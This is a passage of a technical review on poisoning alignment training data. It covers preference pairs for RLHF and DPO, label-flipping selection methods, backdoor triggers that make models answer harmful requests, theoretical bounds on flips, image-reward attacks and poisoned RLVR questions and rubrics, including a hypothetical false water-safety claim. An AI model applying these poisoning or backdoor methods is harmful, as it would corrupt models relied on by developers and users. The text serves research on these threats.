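The 2024 version of the paper gives results for 21 models. The main measure for the first type of attack is how many percentage points more often the poisoned model mentions the name than a clean one does. Fu and colleagues found that the average increase across the four names ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. The increase also varied by name within a single model, as when Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86.1 points more often but Tesla only 5.6.

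Trump was easier to promote than Tesla in Llama-3-8B because the clean model already mentioned Trump more often, 36 times in 8,552 replies compared with five for Tesla. But prior use can't be the whole explanation. Clean Qwen-1.5-14B never mentioned Starbucks, and the attack still raised its rate of Starbucks mentions by 97.5 percentage points. DPO can promote a name the model wasn't already using because it trains directly on the attacker's response, so the policy doesn't have to generate something similar first.

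Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% and fitted a formula to the results. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B it is

ln f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the share of replies that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning rate as a fraction, so that 1% is 0.01. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies f by about 4.2. Putting different rates into the formula gives:

| Poisoning rate | Replies that mention Tesla, according to the formula |
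|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Fu and colleagues' formula for Tesla suggests that the first percentage point of poison makes almost no practical difference and that most of the effect arrives between 3% and 5%. This is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a little poison can change a model dramatically. An attacker who controls 1% of such a dataset would gain very little, but a small effect at 1% doesn't show developers that 5% would be harmless.

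The formula is only a rough guide. In the six combinations of model and name that Fu and colleagues report, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency of mentions by between 1.8 and 6.2. For Trump and Llama-3-8B, the formula predicts mentions in more than 100% of replies at a poisoning rate of 3%, so it must stop holding at some lower rate.

The second type of attack damaged helpfulness most. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score, 63.7 for the clean model, fell by 48 points when the trigger was present. Its honesty score fell by only 6.9 points, and no model's honesty score fell by more than 11.6. These attacks flipped the labels without changing the responses, much as fake votes would, but they also added the trigger to the prompt, which a voter can't do.

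A trigger doesn't have to be an exact phrase. In another test, the researchers added a line with the current year to every prompt and flipped the labels for prompts dated 2024 and 2025. Llama-3-8B also became unhelpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. The years 2020 and 2021 had no such effect, so the model had learned something like "2024 or later" as the trigger. This suggests that a topic or a period might serve as a trigger in forum data, with no secret word for a filter to search for.

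### Why larger models were not reliably safer

Larger models were easier to poison in some model families and harder in others, and some families showed no clear pattern. The table gives the average increase in mentions for three families in the 2024 version of the paper.

| Family | Results by number of parameters, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 billion: 8.0; 1.5 billion: 29.2; 3 billion: 15.7; 7 billion: 31.0; 14 billion: 78.3 |
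| Llama-2 | 7 billion: 66.9; 13 billion: 12.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 billion: 2.3; 9 billion: 0.7 |

Larger models may be safer because they have a better idea of what a sensible answer looks like. They may also be better at picking up rare patterns in their training data, such as poisoned preferences, which would make them more vulnerable. If both effects exist, either could be stronger. Fu and colleagues think the differences between models probably come from pretraining data, architecture and training methods, but they didn't test these causes separately.

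Even after five passes through the poisoned data, Yi-1.5-9B, the most resistant model, mentioned the names in fewer than 10% of replies. None of the models named here has more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current ones.

### Poisoning several stages

The same attack was much more effective in supervised fine-tuning than in preference training. Fu and colleagues compared the two stages for three models. In Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, poisoning the preference data increased mentions by an average of 3.6 points, while poisoning the fine-tuning data increased them by 86.4. For Llama-3-8B, the increases were 42.5 and 95.3 points.

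But fine-tuning usually isn't the last stage, and later training can suppress what a model learned there. Sanderson and colleagues studied this with Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When they poisoned 90 (2%) of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the trigger made the model comply with more than 90% of such requests. After clean preference training with either DPO or PPO, compliance dropped to nearly zero.

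The backdoor was dormant rather than gone. When the researchers also poisoned the preference data with the same trigger, it came back, and the two sets of poison helped each other. With DPO, on the smallest Qwen model, the results were as follows:

| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Harmful requests answered when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
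| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues describe poisoning 0.5% of the data in one stage and 1% in another as the same total budget as poisoning 1.5% in a single stage. But the split attack uses fewer poisoned examples, because there are far fewer refusal examples than preference pairs. If the preference data had the 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used, the split attack took about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on DPO alone took about 640.

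With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on the policy unless the fine-tuning data was also poisoned. This fits the explanation that a policy has to produce a behaviour before it can be rewarded for it. The poisoned fine-tuning examples make the policy more likely to produce the harmful answer, and the poisoned reward model then gives that answer a higher score. Even with 10% of the reward data poisoned, this combined attack failed on the smallest Qwen model, though it worked on the larger models.

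The result for the reward model alone seems to conflict with that of Rando and Tramèr, whose attack succeeded at a 5% poisoning rate, but they also poisoned the fine-tuning data in their main experiments. This can't fully explain the difference, because they write that the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. Another possible reason is that Sanderson and colleagues first trained their models on thousands of refusals, which would leave fewer harmful answers for the reward model to reward.

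The order of the stages also matters. In a sequence of fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, a clean DPO stage suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning so thoroughly that a poisoned reward model couldn't restore it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into the PPO stage when the reward model was also poisoned.

In all of these combinations, one attacker uses the same trigger throughout. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two attackers who used different triggers and attacked different stages. With DPO, the later attacker's trigger had a large effect and the earlier attacker's had a small one. Using both triggers was hardly more harmful than using the later one alone. With PPO, neither trigger had much effect. Unconnected attackers on the web might therefore not have the effect of one strong attack, though several promoting the same product might.

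### How much poison RLHF and DPO need

Sanderson and colleagues offer the most direct comparison because they used the same preference dataset for both methods. DPO alone needed 1.5% of the comparisons to be poisoned to reach 92.8% success, while 5% was not enough to poison a policy through the reward model. They credit an earlier paper, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), with establishing that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO. That paper also found that poisoning DPO can take a fraction of the data when the examples are chosen carefully instead of at random.

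The table puts these results beside the others. The measures differ, so the percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable.

| Experiment | Training method | Poisoned preference data | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | RLHF with PPO | 5% | Harmful answers when the trigger is present |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | RLHF with PPO | 5% | Longer answers on 73.1% of prompts |
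| Sanderson and colleagues | RLHF with PPO | 5%, clean fine-tuning data | Almost none |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | RLHF with best-of-N | 1.0% or 4.6%, poisoned fine-tuning data | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | 3% | Mentions rise by 0.7 to 81.9 points, depending on the model |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 1.5%, clean fine-tuning data | Harmful answers to 92.8% of requests with the trigger |

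Poisoning doesn't always work well against DPO, though. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, far more than in the other DPO experiments. The attack succeeded on only 30% of prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. A comparison of the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses suggests that the models had partly learned the planted preference but that it seldom affected what they generated.

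A possible explanation in the paper is that DPO rewards a gap between the probabilities of two responses rather than a high probability for the preferred one. Suppose the attacker's response has a probability of one in a billion before training and the rejected response one in a million. Training could reverse their order by making the attacker's response ten times as likely and the other a thousand times less likely. The policy would then rank the pair as the attacker wanted but still almost always write something else.

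The gap between learning a preference and acting on it therefore exists in DPO too. It is unclear why this attack was so much weaker than the one by Sanderson and colleagues. One difference is that Sanderson and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters during DPO, while the weaker attack used LoRA, which uses less compute and trains only a small set of added parameters. But Fu and colleagues also used LoRA for some of their training and still got strong effects in several models, so this may not be the main reason.

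Theoretical work gives no simple threshold either for how many comparisons an attacker must add. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) defines the attacker's problem as finding the smallest set of added comparisons that brings the trained policy within a chosen distance of the attacker's target. The size of that set depends on the target and on the clean data already present. Yang and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that misleading RLHF in this way may take many added comparisons. None of this applies to training with purely rule-based rewards, which Sanderson and colleagues leave out because it uses no preference labels.

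### What a web attacker would not control

The researchers in these experiments edited a finished dataset, so they could choose the text of both responses, which one was preferred and, for a backdoor, how the prompt ended. An attacker on a forum can write an answer and try to get it more votes than another, but other people usually write the question and the competing answers. To add a secret word to the prompt, the attacker would have to post the question too.

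The poisoned replies in *Best-of-Venom* would also be hard to plant. Most of their text came from replies that people had already preferred, with a mention of the company added. On a real forum, a near copy of a popular answer that ends with an advertisement would probably be downvoted or attract a moderator. An original answer would be less suspicious, but the attacker would have to earn or fake votes for it. The attacker would also need replies that mention the company with the wrong sentiment to lose their comparisons, so that the reward model learns to favor the intended sentiment and not just any mention of the company.

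The Reddit training set has about 349,000 pairs from 39,000 posts, or roughly nine pairs per post, so one comment can appear in several comparisons. A planted comment that beat several others could create several poisoned pairs, so an attacker might need far fewer than 3,500 comments to create 3,500 pairs. Pairs that share a comment would be less varied than those in the experiment, which could make them less effective.

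The poisoning rates also refer to examples in the final dataset, not to everything an attacker tried to insert. One per cent of WorldPM's 15 million pairs would be 150,000 pairs, over 40 times as many as in the Reddit experiment. Whether an attacker would need that many depends on whether the rate or the number of poisoned examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that a second pass at 3% was less effective than a single pass at 5%, which they took as a sign that the rate matters more. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more when the other feedback was about unrelated subjects. For a narrow topic with few honest comparisons, it seems more plausible that an attacker would need fewer pairs, but none of these experiments tested this on forum votes.

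Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that developers reuse the prompts from the reward data for reinforcement learning. Forum data might not meet the second condition, and developers may train the reward model on it first, as in WorldPM, and then on their own comparisons. None of the experiments above trained the reward model on clean comparisons after the poisoned ones. The closest evidence is that clean preference training suppressed a backdoor that fine-tuning had put in the policy, but a reward model might forget more or less than a policy does.

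## How much does it help the attacker to choose which comparisons to corrupt?

Choosing comparisons carefully has so far cut the number an attacker needs to poison by up to a factor of eight. Most methods for choosing them require the developer's dataset, a model trained on it, or both. Someone who posts on the web rarely has either, so methods that require less knowledge matter more for web-derived rewards.

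### Reversing what the model is surest of

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* compares poisoning random preference pairs with poisoning selected ones in DPO. The researchers first trained a model on clean data, then scored every pair by the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss, which measures how firmly the model has learned the pair's label. A score of 3 means the model gives the label a probability of 95%, while a score of 0.1 means 52%. The researchers poisoned the pairs with the highest scores, because reversing those labels contradicts what the model has learned, while reversing a label with a score near zero changes very little.

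They used the same 42,537 harmlessness pairs as Rando and Tramèr. To plant a backdoor, they flipped a pair's label and added a trigger to its prompt. GPT-4 then rated how harmful the trained model's answers were, from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random pairs | Highest-scoring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
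| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 selected pairs (0.5%) did as much damage as 1,700 random ones (4%). The advantage took time to appear. After two passes, the selected 0.5% had reached only 2.09, against 1.99 for random pairs. However, a second judge, a clean reward model, rated the selected 0.5% somewhat less harmful than the random 4%.

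Selection helped less when the attacker could only flip labels and had no trigger. To make Mistral 7B generally more harmful, the attacker had to poison 25% of the pairs with selection, compared with 50% at random. Even the lower figure means more than 10,600 flips, which the paper calls impractical. A forum voter faces the same limits, although promoting one product is a much narrower aim than making a model harmful on every subject.

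The method may not carry over to RLHF with a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr had tried something similar, poisoning the pairs with the largest reward gap, and it didn't make their attack more efficient. Selecting pairs can also make the poison easier to find. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss removed about 60% of the selected poison from Mistral's training data, but worked poorly against poison in randomly chosen pairs.

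### Flipping labels near a target

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, studied an attacker who can flip labels but can't edit text. The attacker picks one target, such as a particular response, and tries to make the reward model score it above other responses (promotion) or below them (demotion). To make the test hard, the researchers tried to promote the target that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest.

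They chose which labels to flip in two ways. One, a gradient-based method, treats each label as a number that can change gradually and calculates how a small change in it would affect the target's score after training. It then flips the labels with the largest effect. The result depends on the random numbers used to start training, so the method averages over several starting points. The calculation requires too much computation for a large language model.

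The similarity-based method is much simpler. To promote a target, the attacker finds pairs in which the losing response resembles the target and flips the preference so that response wins. Suppose the target recommends a certain frying pan, and the losing responses in three pairs recommend that pan, a similar pan and a bicycle. An attacker who can flip only two pairs would choose the first two. Similarity can be measured on the raw input, on a model's internal representation of it, or on the score from a clean reward model.

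The table gives the results for promotion, using the best method in each domain.

| Domain | Success rate at a given share of flipped labels |
|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 100% at 0.3% |
| Amazon product reviews | 60–70% at 1%; 100% at 5% |
| Three simulated robots | About 90% at 10% for one; just over 50% at 10% for the other two |
| Three Atari video games | Up to nearly 50% at 5% |

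In the chatbot dataset, 0.3% is about 90 of 30,000 labels. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset's limited range of prompts and responses, many of them identical, which lets an attacker flip many labels on responses like the target. Answers on a large forum are more varied, so corrupting the same share of labels would probably achieve less there. The researchers also ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

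The attack also affected the policy. A policy trained with RLHF chose a randomly picked target response less than 1% of the time without poisoning, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. Rando and Tramèr needed around 5% to affect a policy, but they wanted harmful answers to any prompt containing the trigger, whereas this attacker wanted one known response.

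The better method of choosing which comparisons to flip varied by setting. The gradient-based method usually did better on the robot tasks, the two methods were about equal for promotion in the Atari games, and the similarity-based method was clearly better on product reviews when the reward model was a multilayer neural network. An attacker therefore doesn't necessarily gain from using the more sophisticated method.

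### Why standard defences did little

Wu and colleagues tried four defences designed for other kinds of poisoning. Two remove examples that look unusual, a third removes examples with the highest loss, and the fourth, ALIBI, randomises labels during training and then corrects for the noise. They tested three of the four on the chatbot data, because the other was too expensive. None of the three made a significant difference, even when only 0.3% of the labels were flipped.

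ALIBI worked better on product reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, it lowered the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion to about 40%.

The defences come from classification, where an example usually has a correct category. A preference that looks like an error may instead reflect unusual taste, as when a reader prefers the shorter of two explanations. Choosing which pairs to flip probably makes false labels even harder to detect. If the attacker reverses most of the pairs that resemble the target, the false labels agree with one another, so the reward model fits them easily and their loss is no longer high. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

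### Choosing pairs by what they teach

An attacker can also choose pairs by what the reward model learns from them. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs about safety. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable idea. Of 16,384 features, they kept 32 that differed strongly between preferred and rejected responses and that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety.

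They scored each response by adding up the activity of its safe features, subtracting that of its unsafe features, and dividing by its length in tokens. A pair's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. For example, suppose the preferred response is a 20-token refusal with 10 units of safe activity and no unsafe activity, and the rejected response has 40 tokens, 2 units of safe activity and 22 of unsafe activity. The responses score 0.5 and −0.5, so the pair scores 1. A pair of harmless cake recipes would score about 0.

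Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The clean versions had scored 92.3% and 94.9% on the safety part of RewardBench and about 89% on the chat part. Flipping only a small share of the labels made the models much worse at preferring safe responses but hardly worse at judging ordinary chat, so a developer who checked only the chat score would have seen almost no change.

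To choose comparisons this way, the attacker must have the pairs, a reward model trained on them and access to that model's internal activity. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an insider could do than of what a stranger posting on a forum could do.

### How few flips could be enough

Theory can give limits that hold however clever the attacker is, at the price of a simplified model. Yang and colleagues describe each response by a list of numbers, its features, and assume that the policy's preference between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences between their features. Under DPO, flipping a label then changes the training gradient, which determines how the weights move, by a fixed amount:

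shift = β × (features of the preferred response − features of the rejected one)

Training settles where the gradient is zero. To make it settle on the attacker's chosen policy, the shifts from all the flips have to cancel the gradient g that the clean data produces at that policy. No shift is longer than 2β, because the features have a length of at most 1, so

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. If β is 0.1 and the gradient has a length of 10, the attacker needs at least 50 flips, and only if each one pushes at full strength in exactly the right direction.

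Real pairs push in many directions. If μ is the largest overlap between the directions of any two pairs, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap, then K flips can cancel a gradient no longer than

2β × √(K + μK(K − 1))

With β = 0.1, 100 flips can cancel a length of 20 when μ is 1, but only 6.6 when μ is 0.1 and 2 when μ is 0. An attack is therefore easier when the pairs are similar, which fits Wu and colleagues' result on their repetitive chatbot data.

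The same model suggests why poisoning the pairs with the highest DPO scores works. A pair's score is the dot product of its shift and the change that clean training made to the weights, so those pairs, when poisoned, do the most to reverse what the model has learned. That helps an attacker who wants to undo safety training, but the score would be a poor guide for one who wants to promote a brand, which requires moving the weights in some other direction. This is an inference from the two papers, and neither tests it.

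Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues propose a greedy method. It picks the pair whose direction best matches the remaining gradient, subtracts that pair's shift, and repeats. They tested it on Reddit comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test, they chose 7 of 50 pairs and calculated the target that flipping them would produce. Given that target, the method found all seven pairs.

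A solution therefore existed by construction, and 7 of 50 is a poisoning rate of 14%. The test shows that an attacker with full knowledge can find the right flips, but not that flipping a few Reddit labels could produce any policy the attacker wants. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* reused the greedy method with a fixed number of flips. If those flips could not reach the full target, the attack tried a target 90% of the way there, then 80%, and so on down to 10%.

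*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from an attack that already works and looks for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. This is possible when the dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, because different sets of labels can then produce the same learned reward. The researchers applied the method to RankPoison, the attack that makes replies longer, with 5% of the labels flipped. On Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs, it eliminated 20% to 30% of the flips, for example about 2,400 of 8,040. But the attack also became weaker. Replies from Llama 2 7B were 87% longer than a clean model's instead of 108%, and for the smallest model the increase halved.

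On a second dataset, with 73,907 pairs, the saving was only 8% to 13%. There was no saving on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features. The calculation also requires the whole labelled dataset and the reward model's features.

### How many invented pairs it takes to impose a policy

An attacker who can add pairs instead of flipping them faces a different calculation. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* assumes that the attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair with any desired difference in features. Rewards are again weighted sums of features. For RLHF on single responses, this number of added pairs is enough:

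(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖) / 0.278

Here ω is the vector of reward weights that produces the target policy, ‖ω‖ is its length, n is the number of clean pairs, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If λ is 1 and ‖ω‖ is 2, an attacker who supplies the entire dataset needs at most 15 pairs. If the dataset already contains 1,000 clean pairs, the upper limit rises to about 14,400. A real attack might need far fewer, especially if the clean data already points towards the target.

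For DPO, the paper also gives a minimum number of pairs the attacker needs, which grows roughly with the square of the distance between the weights of the starting policy and those of the target. With λ = 1, a tolerance of 1 in that distance and no clean data, the attacker needs at least 292 pairs for a distance of 10 and 3,022 for a distance of 30. Each clean pair lowers the guaranteed minimum by one, so for a large dataset it usually guarantees nothing.

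In the theoretical analysis, DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting policy. Most experiments in the previous section suggest the opposite. One reason may be that the theory adds a penalty for moving DPO's weights away from their starting values, which the standard DPO loss doesn't contain. The theory also concerns an attacker who wants to dictate the whole policy, while the attackers in the experiments try to plant a single behaviour.

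In the RLHF calculation, the added pairs can all be copies of one pair. That makes the mathematics simple, but a developer who removes duplicates would delete nearly all of them.

### Poison with honest labels

All the attacks described so far use false labels. *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which honest people do the labelling. It targets text-to-image models with a reward model that learns from people's choices between two pictures.

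The attacker submits a picture that looks normal to people but that the reward model represents differently. In one example, the attacker wants the image generator to add glasses whenever a prompt mentions an old person. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture and changes its pixels slightly until the list of numbers a CLIP model uses to represent it resembles the list for a picture of someone with glasses. If an annotator prefers this picture for its visible qualities, the reward model learns to score glasses higher.

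The method looks for the picture x that minimises

‖CLIP(x) − CLIP(target)‖² + β‖x − original‖²

where β here sets how much visible change costs. Suppose the original starts at 100 on the first term and 0 on the second. A subtle change that lowers the first to 4 and raises the second to 10 gives a total of 14. Replacing the original with the target picture would reduce the first term to 0, but might raise the second to 500.

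Duan and colleagues report that the attack steered two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion towards the chosen content. They assume the attacker doesn't know the reward model, but both the attack and the reward models in their experiments used CLIP to process pictures, which makes the test easier than one against an unfamiliar system. They also chose content that the clean generator already sometimes produced.

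Text has no direct equivalent of an invisible change to pixels. A human reader and the reward model receive the same words, although different features of the text may influence each.

### What an outsider could still do

The table shows how much each method needs to know.

| Method | Data the attacker needs | Model the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest DPO scores | The clean pairs | One trained on those pairs |
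| Wu and colleagues, gradients | All or some of the pairs | A stand-in can be enough |
| Wu and colleagues, similarity | All or some of the pairs | None, or one that measures similarity |
| Shi and colleagues | The pairs | A reward model, including its internal activity |
| Yang and colleagues | All the pairs | The features and the clean gradient at the target |
| Duan and colleagues | None of the developer's data | An image encoder like the developer's |

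An outsider could try computing the scores with an open model instead of the developer's, but for the DPO scores this looks unreliable. Among the top 0.5% of pairs, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had 22% in common. That would be about 47 of 212 pairs, compared with about one by chance. Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either. The researchers compared only the lists and didn't test whether pairs chosen with one model would poison another.

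Choosing comparisons by similarity works better when the attacker has limited knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that its success fell only slowly as the attacker knew and could change less of the data, though they tested this on robots and video games, not chatbot answers. With the robots, an attacker who didn't know the reward model's architecture did almost as well as one who did.

Forum data also gives outsiders a partial view of the comparisons, because anyone can read the answers and their scores before a developer collects them. Outsiders don't know which pairs the developer will draw, but this may matter little if the draw is random. If an attacker uses votes to reverse 90 of 30,000 pairs and the developer draws a third of the 30,000 at random, the expected number of reversed pairs is 30 of 10,000, the same rate of 0.3%. But if the attacker reversed only pairs from the cooking board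 and the developer takes only the mathematics board, the developer's data will contain none of the reversed pairs.

An attacker who wants to favour a product doesn't need a model to judge whether a losing answer resembles the one to promote, because a person can see which answers recommend the product. This suggests that the attack most open to an outsider is also one of the simplest in this section. Its success on a forum would depend on how many such answers exist and how long the fake votes last, and these experiments measured neither.

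An outsider might not even need fake votes if they wrote helpful answers that all mention the same product. If the answers were good enough, honest readers would vote for them and so supply the labels, as the annotators do in the image attack.

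## Can reference answers and AI graders be poisoned too?

Fake votes can't change a reward that comes from checking an answer, but the question, the reference answer and the AI grader may all depend on text that strangers wrote. Researchers have poisoned questions and graders in experiments. Nobody seems to have planted a false claim on a web page and traced its effect on a reward, so the evidence for that kind of attack is indirect.

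### Why rule-based rewards look safe

Sanderson and colleagues left rule-based rewards out of their experiments because they consider them "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They have in mind group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The policy writes a group of responses to each question, a rule scores them, and training makes each response more or less likely according to its advantage:

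advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose two of eight responses are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right responses each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

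Nobody compares responses here, so there is no preference label for an attacker to flip. However, GRPO only determines how scores change the policy, and the scores can come from any source, including the AI grader that Li and colleagues used to train their *ARES* model. Even when a rule does the scoring, someone has to write or collect the questions and reference answers. Sanderson and colleagues imagine an attacker who can replace fine-tuning examples and preference pairs but can't change the questions used for RLVR.

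### Bad questions and an honest checker

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who adds questions with correct reference answers to the training set and leaves the checking program alone. Each poisoned question contains a trigger and a harmful request. The attacker writes it so that the policy tends to earn the reward when it complies and lose it when it refuses. Training therefore favours harmful behaviour even though the checker works as intended.

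The researchers added 200 poisoned questions to each of three sets, containing 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science and 10,000 programming questions, for an average poisoning rate of about 2%. The science questions came from a dataset refined from web content. The table shows how often the trained models produced harmful answers when the trigger was present, and the range across the three subjects.

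| Model | Clean training set | With 200 poisoned questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.0–13.5% | 71.6–74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.2–15.6% | 61.9–67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.8–11.2% | 60.5–64.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 25.7–25.8% | 67.1–73.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7–11.5% | 72.9–76.3% |

Guo and colleagues report an average increase of 73%, but in these results the average rises from about 15% to 69%, an increase of 54 percentage points. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety and task scores stayed within 1.5 points of those of models trained on clean data.

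The attack worked about equally well when the researchers varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned questions fixed. They conclude that an attacker doesn't need more poisoned questions for a larger dataset. The main experiments used at most 13,000 training questions, though, so it is uncertain whether 200 poisoned questions would be enough among a million.

The attack works because a model that normally refuses still complies occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common. This also makes the backdoor generalize to other kinds of harmful tasks. On those tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model poisoned through RLVR misbehaved 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for one poisoned with the same number of supervised fine-tuning examples. Poisoning through RLHF had the weakest effect of the three methods.

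An outsider would find the attack hard to carry out through web pages. The trigger is a long set of instructions, which Guo and colleagues admit makes it easier to detect. The attacker also has to select the samples carefully. When the researchers skipped one screening step, the attack's success rate on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%. If a pipeline has a language model write new questions from a page, the rewording would probably destroy the trigger. Uploading a poisoned set of finished questions for developers to download looks more feasible.

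The two papers are compatible once their assumptions are clear. Rule-based rewards remove the risk of false preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues also write that there is "no injection surface" for an attacker who wants to corrupt alignment training, but this is true only if outsiders can't influence the questions or the answers.

### When the reference answer is wrong

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error in a checked reward, a false reference answer and a fault in the program that compares a response with it. Both happen without an attacker. The paper cites wrong reference answers in a database benchmark and tests in a software benchmark that cover too little.

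Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* that training reinforces a false reference answer only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. In the earlier example, somebody recorded the sum of all primes below 20 as 87 instead of 77. If the policy never writes 87, every response fails and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes writes 87, training makes that answer more common.

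Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 mathematics problems and replaced some reference answers with text the model was unlikely to write. With 10% of the answers replaced, the model averaged 44.5 on six mathematics benchmarks. With 50% replaced, it averaged 36.1, still well above its score of 24.8 before training. The false answers did harm because the model almost never produced them, and so it learned little from those problems.

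False answers that the policy does produce are more dangerous. In a simplified analysis, the right answers still win early in training if they start out more likely than the false ones and the share of questions with false answers is below

ρ = γC / (γC + N)

Here C and N are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and corrupted questions, and γ measures how much learning the right answer to one question helps with another. If C and N are equal, the limit is one third when γ is 0.5 and about 5% when γ is 0.05. Mathematics problems share methods, so clean ones can help the policy resist a few false answers. Learning unrelated facts doesn't help in judging a particular product, which suggests that clean questions offer much less protection against false claims about products.

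*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a simpler measure, J, which is the share of right responses that pass the check minus the share of wrong responses that pass. If a set of tests accepts 95% of right programs and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.65. Errors in the check mostly slow learning while J is positive, but wrong answers come to dominate when it is negative. Experiments with artificial errors on programming tasks confirmed this boundary at zero.

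A dataset could have a high J overall while the reward is reversed on one topic. If a planted reference answer is false, the check accepts that answer and rejects the true one. For a policy that chooses between those two answers, J is −1 on that question, even if the other 99,999 questions are unaffected. This is an inference, but it follows the same logic as the distinction between local and global poisoning rates.

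### Following one false claim into a reward

A hypothetical seller of water filters publishes a clear, detailed guide for hikers. It explains how to choose, clean and store a filter, but it also falsely claims that boiling stream water doesn't kill parasites. The following account of what would happen to this claim is inferred from published descriptions of the pipelines.

The guide first has to get into the sample. *ARES* started from only about 100 million tokens of text from public collections, so it would probably miss any single page. If it did pick up the guide, a language model would then filter out pages that are badly written, consist mostly of boilerplate or lack the context for a question, and the guide has none of these faults.

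Another language model then writes a question, such as how to make stream water safe to drink, along with the reference answer and the rubric. If the model has learned that boiling works, it may leave the false claim out, but its instructions are to base the answer on the page. It might write a rubric that gives 5 points for recommending a filter and 3 for warning that boiling is not enough, and deducts 4 for recommending boiling.

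In *ARES*, a second model checks whether the question makes sense without the page, whether the answer is faithful to the page, and whether the question gives the answer away. The false answer passes because it matches the page. If the first model had corrected the claim, the correct answer might have failed the faithfulness check. Asking more models to answer from the same page wouldn't help, because they would all read the same false claim.

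The checks on the rubric are no better at catching a falsehood, because they cover its wording, its weights and whether it includes the key requirements of the question. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) describes a similar method that uses checklists, and reports a large model's ratings of 10,000 of them. One criterion was whether each item was relevant to the question and the reference answer, but an item that repeats a false reference answer is still relevant to that answer.

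During training, the AI grader compares each response with the rubric:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Recommends a filter and warns that boiling is not enough | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Recommends a filter and doesn't mention boiling | 5 |
| Recommends either a filter or boiling | 5 − 4 = 1 |

This rubric can do damage even if the policy never produces the false warning. If half the policy's responses mention boiling and half don't, training favours those that leave it out. A false yes-or-no reference answer has no effect until the policy gives that answer, but a rubric can also lower the scores of responses that include true statements.

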